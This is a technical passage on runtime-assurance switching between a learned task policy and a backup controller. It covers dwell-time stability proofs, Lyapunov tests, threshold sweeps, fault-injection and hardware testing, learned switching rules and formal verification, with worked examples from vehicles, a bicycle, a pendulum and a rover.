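The damping can remove the added energy if it has enough time between switches. The *average dwell time* measures this. A switching pattern has average dwell time τ if the number of switches in any interval of length *t* is at most

*N*₀ + *t*/τ.

The constant *N*₀ is the *chatter bound*, which permits a few quick switches as long as slower ones make up for them. With τ = 35 seconds and *N*₀ = 2, any 100-second interval can contain at most four switches.

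The stability condition depends on the rate λ at which each function falls while its controller is active, here 0.02 per second, and on the largest factor μ by which one function can exceed the other in the same state. *V*₁ is between *V*₀ and 4*V*₀, so μ is 4. But a Lyapunov function multiplied by a positive constant is still a Lyapunov function, so the designer can use *V*₁/2 instead. It lies between *V*₀/2 and 2*V*₀, which lowers μ to 2.

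The proof takes a few lines. Let *V* be the function of whichever controller is active:

1. Between switches, *V* falls by the factor e^(−λ*t*) in *t* seconds.
2. At a switch, the state doesn't jump, but *V* now refers to the other function, so it rises by at most the factor μ.
3. After *t* seconds with *N* switches, *V* is therefore at most μ^*N* × e^(−λ*t*) times its starting value.
4. With *N* ≤ *N*₀ + *t*/τ, this is at most μ^*N*₀ × e^((ln μ/τ − λ)*t*) times the starting value.

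The exponent is negative, and the state goes to zero, if

τ > ln μ/λ.

In the example, this is ln 2/0.02, or about 34.7 seconds. With unscaled functions, the same formula gives 69.3 seconds.

Kloos and Majumdar round the result up to 45 decision periods, or 35.3 seconds. At this dwell time, the bound on the energy takes about 30 minutes to halve, compared with 35 seconds for either controller alone. The real system may settle much faster, but a designer who wants a guaranteed speed of recovery needs a dwell time well above the minimum.

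The theorem goes back to Hespanha and Morse's *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), which proves that any finite family of stable linear systems has such a dwell time, whatever the chatter bound. For nonlinear systems, the proof also assumes that some finite μ exists, which can fail even for simple functions. If one controller's function is *x*² and the other's is *x*⁴, their ratio has no upper limit, so the proof gives no dwell time.

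They also warn against a fixed dwell time for every controller in nonlinear systems, because the state can become infinite before that time is up. For example, if a bad controller makes *x* grow at the rate *x*², a state that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one second. They instead propose a form of hysteresis in which the monitor changes controllers only when another one's accumulated error is smaller by a set factor. They show that this rule produces an average dwell time by itself, even with noise. But the rule is for choosing among candidate controllers, none of which is known to be right, and a safety handover can't wait for the accumulated errors to differ by that factor.

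The condition is too strict in one respect, because it assumes the worst possible factor μ at every switch. In the example, *V*₁ quadruples only if the monitor hands control to the backup on the *x*₁ axis and returns it to the task policy on the *x*₂ axis. If the backup keeps control for exactly half a turn, *V*₁ doesn't rise.

### Guaranteeing a dwell time when handovers are forced

The monitor can't postpone a handover without breaking the safety rule, but it can still guarantee some dwell time because it controls when the task policy resumes. Each handover after the first requires an earlier return to the task policy, so limiting the returns also limits the handovers.

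Kloos and Majumdar treat this as a game. An adversary chooses how many periods pass before each forced handover, with a minimum of one, and the monitor chooses how long the backup then stays in charge. The monitor can win without observing the adversary's moves by keeping the backup in charge for 2 × 45 − 1 = 89 periods every time. Even if the task policy runs for only one period, the two switches then span 90 periods, an average of 45 periods per switch.

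Their improved version also counts the periods when the task policy was in control. After each handover, it picks the shortest hold that would meet the required average even if the next handover came after only one period. It never holds longer than 89 periods, and each decision needs only a few arithmetic operations.

Even so, the improved strategy gives the task policy much less time in control. In simulation, the task policy had control for 0.754 of the time with immediate returns and 0.063 with the improved strategy, which kept the system stable. (The immediate-return rule described above would give 19 of every 22 periods, or 0.86, so the simulated rule was probably slightly different.) No strategy with the same average dwell time could raise the share above 7/90, or about 0.078, because the task policy always reaches the forbidden crossing within 7 periods.

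In this example, a designer who follows the theorem gives up almost all the benefit of the new controller, because the damping is very weak and the task policy needs a handover on every turn.

### One function for both controllers

If the same Lyapunov function decreases under both controllers, μ is 1 and the required dwell time is zero, so the system is stable however often the monitor switches.

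Kloos and Majumdar's second example, steering a bicycle, is such a case, although they treat it with a dwell time. The monitor checks every millisecond, and the backup takes over when the task policy might demand a torque above the limit. They calculate that an average dwell time of 27 milliseconds is enough. In simulations with disturbances, the task policy had control for 71% to 82% of the time, which was more than 99.8% of the time it was allowed to have control.

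The dwell time in this example is wrong, however, because it relies on an energy that falls at about 17.9 per second under both controllers. According to the paper's equations, the task policy's slowest motion decays at only 1.06 per second, so no quadratic energy can fall faster than 2.1 per second along it. With the paper's ratio of μ = 2.6, the theorem would require a dwell time of at least 0.45 seconds.

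The bicycle is stable anyway. In both cases, *x*₂ changes at the rate *x*₁. The backup changes *x*₁ at the rate −5.22*x*₁ − 6.60*x*₂, and the task policy at the rate −10*x*₁ − 9.46*x*₂. Take the function

*V* = *x*₁² + 2*x*₁*x*₂ + 15*x*₂².

Its rate of change is −8.4*x*₁² + 6.3*x*₁*x*₂ − 13.2*x*₂² under the backup and −18*x*₁² − 8.9*x*₁*x*₂ − 18.9*x*₂² under the task policy. Both are negative everywhere except at zero, so this bicycle needs no dwell time for stability. The good simulation results therefore don't show that the dwell-time strategy has little downside in general.

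For linear systems, a computer can search for a shared quadratic function, or prove that none exists, using the same linear matrix inequalities that designers use for recoverable sets. The search is unnecessary for stable linear systems whose matrices satisfy a certain algebraic condition, because Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse show in *Stability of switched systems* that these systems always have a shared quadratic function. The simplest case is matrices that give the same product in either order.

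The search for a shared Lyapunov function can fail even when the system is stable under any switching. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) explain in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that a switched linear system is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when such a function exists, but the function may not be quadratic. Its contours can be arbitrarily complicated, which makes a numerical search hard.

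Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, give an example with two state variables, equivalent to a damped mass on a spring whose stiffness switches between 0.06 and 1.94. No quadratic function of the state decreases over time under both stiffnesses, but a function made of several quadratic pieces does, which proves that the system is stable under any switching.

The test is also stricter than necessary for a monitor, since it requires stability under every switching pattern, including those that the handover and return conditions would never produce. Kloos and Majumdar's first example has no shared function of any kind because one pattern makes it unstable, even though many others do not.

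### Several functions that fall from switch to switch

The third test uses one function per controller and compares its values at switching times. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) proves a version that also covers nonlinear systems. Whenever a controller takes over, its function must be lower than it was when that controller last gave up control. A state that starts close to zero then stays close to zero. An earlier theorem imposed a stronger condition by comparing the functions of successive controllers with each other. The usual reference for the method is *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998).

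The first table of switches fails this test because *V*₁ is 1 when the task policy gives up control and 2.5 when it gets control back.

Lin and Antsaklis also describe a simpler version, which requires that the energy not rise at any switch, and call it quite conservative. It works well when the switch always happens on a known boundary. Lecture slides from TU Delft show a system that follows one linear law where *x*₁ ≤ 0 and another where *x*₁ > 0. The two laws have no shared energy function, but *x*₁² + 3*x*₂² decreases under the first and 10*x*₁² + 3*x*₂² decreases under the second. The two functions are equal on the boundary, where *x*₁ is zero, so the energy doesn't jump and the system is stable however often it crosses.

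Using the test to analyse a finished design is difficult in practice because the designer has to know, or at least bound, the state at every future switch. Finding suitable functions is also hard, although for linear systems the designer can again search for them with matrix inequalities.

A monitor can avoid the first difficulty by applying the test while the system runs. It stores the value of *V*₁ at each handover and returns control only when *V*₁ is below the stored value and the safety rule allows it. In Kloos and Majumdar's first example, this return rule guarantees stability:

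- While the task policy is in control, *V*₁ falls by at least 1.6% per period.
- At the return, *V*₁ is lower than at the last handover, so its value falls from each handover to the next.
- The backup never has to hold control indefinitely. *V*₁ can't exceed four times *V*₀, which falls by 2% per second, so *V*₁ is below the stored value after 69.3 seconds at the latest.

In fact it takes much less time. After four periods under the backup, the state has made half a turn. *V*₁ is the same as at the handover, except that damping has lowered it by about 6%, so the task policy gets control back. The state completes the turn in another four periods, and then the next handover is due.

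The task policy therefore has control half the time, about eight times as much as under the dwell-time strategy, and the system settles as fast as it would under either controller alone. The system switches every 3.1 seconds, although the theorem's condition requires an average of 34.7 seconds between switches. The dwell-time rule performs poorly here mostly because it ignores the state.

The improvement requires knowing a Lyapunov function for the task policy. This is realistic for a software upgrade that engineers have already analysed, as Kloos and Majumdar assume, but it is rarely realistic for a neural network.

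### What a bounded recoverable set adds

The safety rule in the first example sets no limit on the state's distance from the centre. Suppose the designer adds a limit of 10 units. The states within that limit are a valid recoverable set, because the backup only brings the state closer to the centre. A monitor that hands over to the backup before the state can leave this set keeps it there, whatever the return condition is.

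With immediate returns, the state would still grow from a distance of 1 to the limit in about two minutes. From then on, the backup would push it inwards a little, the task policy would regain control, and the growth would resume. The instability would appear as an endless oscillation, although the system would never break a constraint.

Bounded swings that don't die out are much better than unlimited growth, but they are still a fault. The system doesn't reach its goal, and its motors work constantly. It also spends its time near the edge of the recoverable set, where an error in the model or a late handover does the most harm. A count of violations wouldn't reveal the problem, so designers should also check whether the swings die out.

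The protection works only if the recoverable set is bounded in every direction in which switching could drive the state. The vehicle's set limits its speed near the wall but includes every stopped position, however far from the wall, so the monitor would not intervene if switching made the vehicle drift away from the wall.

A dwell time can also work with a safe set. *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)*, a 2025 paper on robots that switch between groups of controlled quantities, proves that the state stays bounded with a suitable dwell time. Its proof that the state also stays in the safe set requires a margin condition, because even a stable system can overshoot its limits after a switch.

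### Learned controllers and unknown dynamics

The theorems so far assume that both controllers are stable and that the designer knows how fast their functions fall. A learned task policy usually comes with neither guarantee. The proof of the dwell-time bound still works if the task policy makes its function grow, provided that the growth has a known limit. Suppose the function grows at most at rate *g* while the task policy is in control for *a* seconds. The backup then has to stay in charge for more than

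(*ga* + 2 ln μ)/λ

seconds, where the 2 stands for the two switches in each cycle. With the numbers of the first example, a growth rate of 0.1 per second and 5.5 seconds of control per turn, the hold rises from 64 to 97 seconds. Without any bound on *g*, the designer has to fall back on a bounded recoverable set.

A policy that keeps learning during operation also uses up some of the stability margin. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), the required average dwell time is

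ln ν/(γ − *L*ρ),

where ν is the jump at a switch, γ the rate of decay, ρ the speed of adaptation and *L* a constant for how strongly adaptation affects the energy. Without adaptation, the paper's example needs 1.30 seconds. If adaptation used up half of the decay, it would need 2.60. Delay enters the formula in the same way, so a slow sensor makes quick returns more dangerous as well as lengthening the lead time. In the paper's simulations, the stable region shrank steadily as the delay grew.

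Some methods let a learning algorithm pick the controller. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) describes one that favours controllers with a good record and rarely changes its choice. Rare switching on average still permits several switches in quick succession, which could make the state grow without bound. The paper therefore adds a filter that keeps every controller in place for at least τ steps, with

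τ > log κ/log(1/ρ).

Here ρ is the long-run factor by which a controller shrinks the state at each step, and κ allows for temporary growth. After τ steps the state is at most κρ^τ times its former size, and the condition requires this factor to be less than 1. For κ = 5 and ρ = 0.9, the minimum is 16 steps. As with any dwell time, a safety monitor must not apply this minimum to the task policy.

All these formulas require the designer to know the decay rates. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) addresses systems whose dynamics are unknown. The system has to pass through a sequence of modes, and the next mode is known only once the system enters the current one. The algorithm decides how long to stay in each mode and how to control the system there. It estimates the dynamics from noisy data as it runs, and computes the control law and the minimum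 dwell time from that estimate.

Their safety condition limits the expected squared size of the state at each switch to

α × (its expected squared size at the previous switch) + βσ²,

where α is a number below 1 that the designer chooses, σ² is the noise level and β depends on the controllers. Over many switches, this keeps the average at or below βσ²/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, for example, that is 2βσ². The condition is therefore a limit on an average. It allows an occasional large excursion, which a vehicle near a wall can't afford.

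They also bound the extra cost of not knowing the dynamics. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows with the number of switches to the power 3/4, plus a term for switches that raise the cost of later ones. Without that term, the bound on the average extra cost per switch falls by a factor of ten over the first 10,000 switches, so learning helps, but slowly.

The algorithm may delay any switch until the dwell time is over, whereas a safety monitor must hand over control at once. A designer could use the method to learn how long the backup should stay in control, but would have to get the lead time and the recoverable set from elsewhere.

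Results for linear systems don't automatically carry over to nonlinear ones. Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues assume linear modes with known costs. Lu and Mo make the same assumptions in their work on hold times, except that the task gain is unknown. The dwell-time theorem and Branicky's test also cover nonlinear systems if suitable functions exist, but these functions are easy to find only for linear systems.

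When controllers have memory, their internal states must also stay bounded. In *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (Lu and Mo, 2022), each controller keeps its own running estimate of the system's state, based on noisy measurements. Both controllers update their estimates with the command that was actually applied, even when the other controller issued it. The handover trigger is again the difference between the two controllers' commands.

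As in the designs for directly measured states, the average cost stays finite for any threshold and hold time, so a designer can tune both by trial and error without making the system unstable. This result, too, holds only for linear systems with Gaussian noise. For a neural network that steers from camera images, a long hold and a bounded recoverable set are sensible precautions, but none of these theorems proves that the oscillations will die out.

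## Testing a switching rule and setting its thresholds

The proofs for switching rules assume accurate models, known delays and, in many cases, linear controllers. Designers need tests to check whether a rule still works when these assumptions hold only approximately, and to get the numbers for setting its thresholds.

### Five measures

| Measure | How to count it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
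| Missed handovers | Share of the runs needing a handover in which it came too late or not at all | Whether the trigger or the lead time was at fault |
| Needless handovers | Share of safe runs, or number per hour, in which the backup took over without need | What the task policy would have done next |
| Margin at the closest point | Smallest value of *h* in each run, with the worst runs listed separately | Whether the rule or an easy scenario kept the margin large |
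| Share of time under the task policy | Time in control divided by total time | Late handovers, which also raise the share |
| Switches per hour | Handovers and returns together | A backup that never releases, which gives a low count |

Hobbs and colleagues also suggest measuring how strongly an intervention changes the command.

Needless handovers are the hardest to count because the takeover changes what happens next. In a simulator, testers can check whether a handover was needed by restarting from the saved state with the task policy in control. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used such restarts to measure recoverability, first checking that they reproduced the original run. All 3,000 seeded replays matched the recorded motion exactly, but a stricter check without noise showed that some restarted runs received different sensor data, so the team repeated those runs. Testers can't rerun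 a moment on hardware, so they need an agreed standard there, such as the 1.5-second limit for Auto GCAS.

### Sweeping the threshold

In a threshold sweep, the tester runs the monitor at many threshold values and plots missed handovers against needless ones. This takes two sets of runs, one in which the task policy fails and one in which it behaves well.

Suppose the vehicle always approaches the wall at 10 m/s. In the failing runs, the task policy never brakes, and the backup needs 16 m on average to stop the vehicle, with a standard deviation of 1 m because delays and road surface vary. In the good runs, the task policy starts braking by itself 20 m from the wall on average, also with a standard deviation of 1 m. If both distances follow a bell curve, a fixed handover distance gives these rates:

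| Handover distance | Missed, in failing runs | Needless, in good runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 50% | 0.003% |
| 17 m | 16% | 0.1% |
| 18 m | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 19 m | 0.1% | 16% |
| 20 m | 0.003% | 50% |

At 18 m the two error rates are equal, but one failing run in 44 hits the wall. The designer should decide how many missed handovers the application can tolerate, then pick the threshold that causes the fewest needless handovers within that limit. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Steadier timing would make it possible to reduce both. If it halved the spread of the backup's stopping distance, a threshold of 18 m would miss only 0.003% of failing runs, though it would still interrupt 2.3% of good ones. Real distances may not follow a bell curve that far from the average, so the very low rates need separate tests.

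The final test has to use runs that were not used to set the thresholds. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the thresholds of several monitors so that each would raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On held-back runs, the rates ranged from 2.3% to 26.5%. One simple monitor, which raised an alarm when a robot arm stopped making progress, did worse than never intervening. Its false alarm rate was 7.25% with one of the two robot policies, and it would have been worth using only below 1.01%. When the team instead chose thresholds to minimise the cost of interventions, the thresholds for five of eight combinations of monitor and intervention never triggered on the new runs.

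They also found that the usual accuracy scores can be misleading. Every failed run had run out of time, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When they scored the progress monitor on only the early part of each run, its result fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. Every sweep should therefore include a step counter and a random alarm as baselines.

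Sweeping several settings together can show which ones matter. In simulation, Jäger and colleagues varied the look-ahead of their delivery robot's monitor and the hysteresis ratio for returning control. A longer look-ahead made the robot safer, while the hysteresis ratio had no systematic effect.

### Replacing the task policy with a bad one

A good task policy rarely comes near the edge of the recoverable set, so many hours of normal operation may test the rule only a few times. Testers therefore substitute a faulty policy, as Jäger and colleagues did by inverting the steering.

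Random commands are a weak test of a switching rule. If the vehicle's command varies randomly between braking at 5 m/s² and accelerating at 2 m/s², it averages out to gentle braking, and the vehicle usually stops long before the wall. A better test uses an adversary with access to the monitor's rule. In every period, the adversary selects the action that uses up the most margin among those the monitor accepts, so the handover always comes at the last permitted moment.

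The injected faults should also include kinds that the designer did not have in mind. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty route commands. The car skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area, or wasted so much of its budget that it could no longer reach its goal. Such commands can be perfectly safe as driving. Each method faced 108 faulty runs:

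| Monitor | Faults detected | Takeovers per run | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 44% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 0% | 1.4 | 44% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 41% | 30.3 | 44% |
| Mission rules and driving safety, predicted states | 59% | 5.4 | 73% |

The Simplex monitor missed every fault because its constraints didn't include the mission rules. The monitor that checked only the present state intervened most often but didn't help, since it usually acted after the mission was already in trouble. Frequent takeovers are therefore not evidence that a monitor protects the mission. The 108 runs covered only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they were less varied than one might expect from that many runs.

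### Adding delay, noise and model error

The next step is to disturb the sensors and the computer. *FaultGene* (2026) does this in hardware-in-the-loop tests, which run driving software on real computing hardware in a closed loop. The tests delay the sensor data, change the assumed positions and angles of the sensors, and flip individual bits in the processors.

Testers learn more by increasing a fault until the rule fails than by trying one plausible value, because this shows how much margin the rule has. They also need to combine faults. Suppose the vehicle hands over control 17.35 m from the wall at 10 m/s, which allows for a total delay of 0.5 seconds under the worst-case acceleration. If the test policy holds its speed, the vehicle still stops in time with a delay of 0.73 seconds, so the rule appears to have a margin of 0.23 seconds, but there is no margin if the policy accelerates at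 2 m/s².

### Two neural networks on real hardware

Hardware tests come last but are essential. Jäger and colleagues' robot, for example, failed on real pavements with settings that had kept it safe in simulation. Nesti and colleagues tested their Simplex design on two physical systems, each controlled by a small neural network trained in simulation.

The first system was an inverted pendulum. The backup is a linear controller, and the monitor calculates an index *x*ᵀ*Px*, which is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of an ellipse of recoverable states. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1, about a third of the way from the centre to the edge. To check the ellipse, the team simulated the backup from a grid of points on its edge, then repeated this with the model's parameters varied by 5%. The backup recovered every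 time. On the real pendulum, the network could not keep the pole balanced after a strong push, and the backup caught the pole and later returned control.

The second system was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 m long, using laser distance measurements. The monitor defines three zones around obstacles. In the outer two, the backup limits the speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person has to confirm before the network regains control. The team ran three stress tests:

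- **Full speed at a wall.** They replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the top speed of about 3 m/s. The zones slowed the rover and stopped it before the wall.
- **A sudden obstacle.** Someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond period.
- **A simulated attack.** They doubled the network's output, which raised its maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, and the zones limited its speed several times, but it finished the course without a stop.

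The tests cover a good range of faults, but the paper shows only one run of each stress test. The side zones are smaller than the front zone because the corridor is only about 2 m wide and larger ones would have caused many needless stops. The team justifies the smaller side zones by noting that the network can't command more than 1 m/s, but that is an assumption about the task policy, and the simulated attack violated it. The rover did not hit a wall in that run, but the full-speed test covered only the front.

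### How much a clean record proves

If each trial has a probability *p* of a missed handover, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some value, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5% at that value. This gives the *rule of three*:

*p* < 3/*n*, approximately.

If no handover is missed in 3,000 trials, the results support only a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000. One miss raises that upper bound to about 1 in 630. Jäger and colleagues' robot kept to its limit in all 86 interventions with a single backup, which supports a failure rate below about 3.4%.

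The rule applies to timing as well. Nesti and colleagues timed the pendulum's control loop 10,000 times, and the slowest run took 3.976 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond period. These measurements can't exclude a rate of 3 late runs in 10,000, which at 250 runs per second would mean one every 13 seconds. The monitor switches when an output is late, so a late run should cause a needless handover rather than a fall.

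The trials must be independent, because a thousand variations of ten recorded drives provide far less evidence than a thousand separate drives. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used 481 task variants derived from ten basic tasks. When they accounted for this grouping, the uncertainty range for one monitor's cost became more than twice as wide.

In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means a probability of one in a billion, according to Hobbs and colleagues. To support a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by testing alone, an aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours, about 340,000 years, without a failure. Designers can support a low accident rate with less testing by multiplying two rates. If normal operation needs the backup once in 1,000 hours, and tests with a faulty policy support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, accidents should happen less than once in a million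 hours. This estimate holds only if the faulty policy creates situations at least as hard as those in normal operation.

### Searching for the best rule

A computer can also search for the whole switching rule. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to choose between the task policy and the backup at every step. It earns a reward of 1 for each step under the task policy and a large penalty for a violation. With a discount factor γ, the total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). They set the penalty to

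1/(γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where *n* is the number of possible states. If a rule breaks a constraint, it does so within *n* steps, and even then the discounted penalty outweighs everything the rule could earn. They prove that the best rule under this reward is safe if a safe rule exists, and that no safe rule gives the task policy more discounted time in control.

A searched rule can give the task policy more control than a rule based on the recoverable set. Suppose a vehicle is 30 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, and the backup controller, which can only brake, can no longer stop it in time. A recoverable-set rule would have switched to the backup earlier. The searched rule can leave the task policy in control if that policy reliably steers around the obstacle. Safety then depends on the task policy, which has not been proved safe.

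Miller and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks in which one or more vehicles follow a leader without coming too close. They trained each network on 4 million simulated steps and kept the best-performing version that had no violations. For comparison, a second monitor computed a reach set for the task policy and switched if the set touched an unsafe state. Like the racing-car check of Musau and colleagues, this monitor can hand over too late. They used the actual recoverable set only for cruise control. The shares in the table are averages over 100 randomised scenarios per task, and the decision times come from a separate run with the starting positions used in training.

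| Task | Task policy's share, learned rule | Task policy's share, reach set | Decision time, learned rule | Decision time, reach set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65% | 20% | 3.6 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Following in a plane | 57% | 7% | 3.3 ms | 40 ms |
| The same, with an obstacle | 53% | 78% | 3.4 ms | 97 ms |
| Aircraft in three dimensions | 89% | 48% | 3.8 ms | 193 ms |
| Four followers | 47% | 54% | 6.2 ms | 876 ms |

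Neither rule caused a violation in the 100 scenarios, which supports a failure rate below about 3% per task. The learned rule was faster in all five tasks. It gave the task policy more time in three of them and less in the other two, where the training evidently didn't find the best rule.

With a monitor that only simulated the task policy ahead, the vehicle broke the distance limit in two of three cruise-control runs, each from a different starting position. The task policy had control for about two thirds of the time in those runs, so a high share alone does not show that a switching rule is safe. The reach-set monitor also failed in one run, which a correct recoverable set should prevent, but that run may have started outside the set.

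The safety theorem applies only to the exact best rule, so it is of limited use for trained networks, which approximate that rule. The penalty it requires also grows too fast with the number of states, *n*, to use as stated. At the discount factor of 0.995 used by Miller and colleagues, a system with a million states would need a penalty of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. They replaced *n* with the length of a training episode, 150 or 400 steps, which gives penalties of about 420 and 1,500, but the argument then covers only runs of that length. A designer could let a recoverable-set check overrule the learned rule, which would restore the usual proof but give up some of the extra time for the task policy.

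### What a formal proof covers

Computer-checked proofs can cover situations that no test reaches. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, formalised the Simplex design in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The task policy can be a black box. To prove a particular system safe, the designer has to show three things:

1. The system starts in a safe state, with either the monitor's condition or a chosen handover property true.
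2. While the task policy runs and the monitor checks often enough, the system stays safe. If the monitor's condition fails, the handover property holds.
3. From any state with the handover property, the backup keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The example is a vehicle that must stay a set distance from a wall. The proof assumes that the task policy's acceleration never exceeds a known limit, that the brakes slow the vehicle at exactly that rate, that the measurements are exact, and that the backup acts as soon as a check fails. It also assumes a maximum time between checks, a requirement the team discovered only while writing the proof. The framework does not specify how control returns to the task policy, although the paper sketches how to add this.

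The paper's printed thresholds can't be right in general. For a vehicle 20 m from its limit that can accelerate and brake at up to 5 m/s², the formulas allow 2 seconds between checks and let the task policy continue up to 32 m, 12 m past the limit. A vehicle that accelerates from rest at 4 m/s² passes the check after 2 seconds and crosses the limit just over a second later. The formula also subtracts a time from a speed, so the mistake is probably in the printed text rather than the machine-checked proof. An engineer who copied the printed version would build an unsafe monitor, so the code also needs to be checked against the proof.

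Other proofs address the monitor's error rates. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) considers systems whose state is visible only through uncertain observations. Given a probabilistic model of the system, the method checks whether any sequence of observations up to a fixed length leads to a missed or false alarm. This guarantee is much stronger than one from sampling, but it holds only up to that length and only if the model's probabilities are right.

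Hobbs and colleagues recommend proving the parts separately and stating what each proof assumes about the other parts. Those assumptions are then useful things to test. For example, the crashes in Desai and colleagues' drone simulations happened because the backup started later than the proof assumed.

### From symptom to cause

Logs of the state, both proposed commands and the active controller are usually enough to tell the following problems apart.

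| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Many short takeovers | The return threshold is too close to the handover threshold, or noise crosses both | Move the return threshold further into the recoverable set, or hold the backup longer; leave the handover threshold alone |
| Late takeovers | The delay budget is incomplete, a time threshold ignores speed, or a risk critic discounts too heavily | Measure the delay from sensor to brakes, then increase the look-ahead or correct the threshold |
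| Takeovers far from danger | The estimate of the recoverable set is too small, or the rule assumes the worst action at all times | Use a tighter set, predict the backup's path at run time, or check the action actually proposed |
| Growing oscillation | Each switch adds energy to the system, or an inactive controller accumulates error | Return control only when the task policy's energy function is below its value at the last handover, or hold the backup longer; add anti-windup |
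| A backup that never releases | The backup comes to rest outside the return region, or a sensor fault persists | Add a release condition for standstill, or call a person |
| Takeovers only in unfamiliar scenes | The uncertainty trigger reacts to missing data | Replay the scenes to see whether the task policy would have coped; if so, collect data there and reset the threshold |

A late takeover and a weak backup can look alike because both end in a violation with the backup in control. If the state at the handover was already outside the recoverable set, the trigger was late. Otherwise, the backup or the model used to compute the set is at fault.

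### After the task policy is retrained

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't need to repeat the safety verification when the task policy changes. This is true if the proof covers any action the policy might take, but most thresholds in a working system also depend on tests with a particular policy.

The new policy may approach the edge of the recoverable set more often. If it needs the backup once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000, the same miss rate leads to ten times as many accidents. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that a policy trained with a safety monitor always risks becoming dependent on it. Such a policy may drive toward a wall because the monitor always stopped it during training.

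Retraining the task policy can also invalidate the trigger. A risk critic was trained on states the old policy visited, and a conformal threshold limits false alarms only for runs like those used to set it. A switching rule like Miller and colleagues' was trained to recognize when one particular task policy can be left in control. The side zones of Nesti and colleagues' rover depend on a speed limit that might not hold for a new network. A larger network may also delay the monitor if they share a processor.

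When the task policy changes, tests that replaced it with an artificial adversary remain valid as long as the monitor, the backup and the timing are unchanged. The designer has to repeat the measurements that involve the real policy, starting with the good runs in the threshold sweep, the number of handovers per hour and the share of time the policy is in control.
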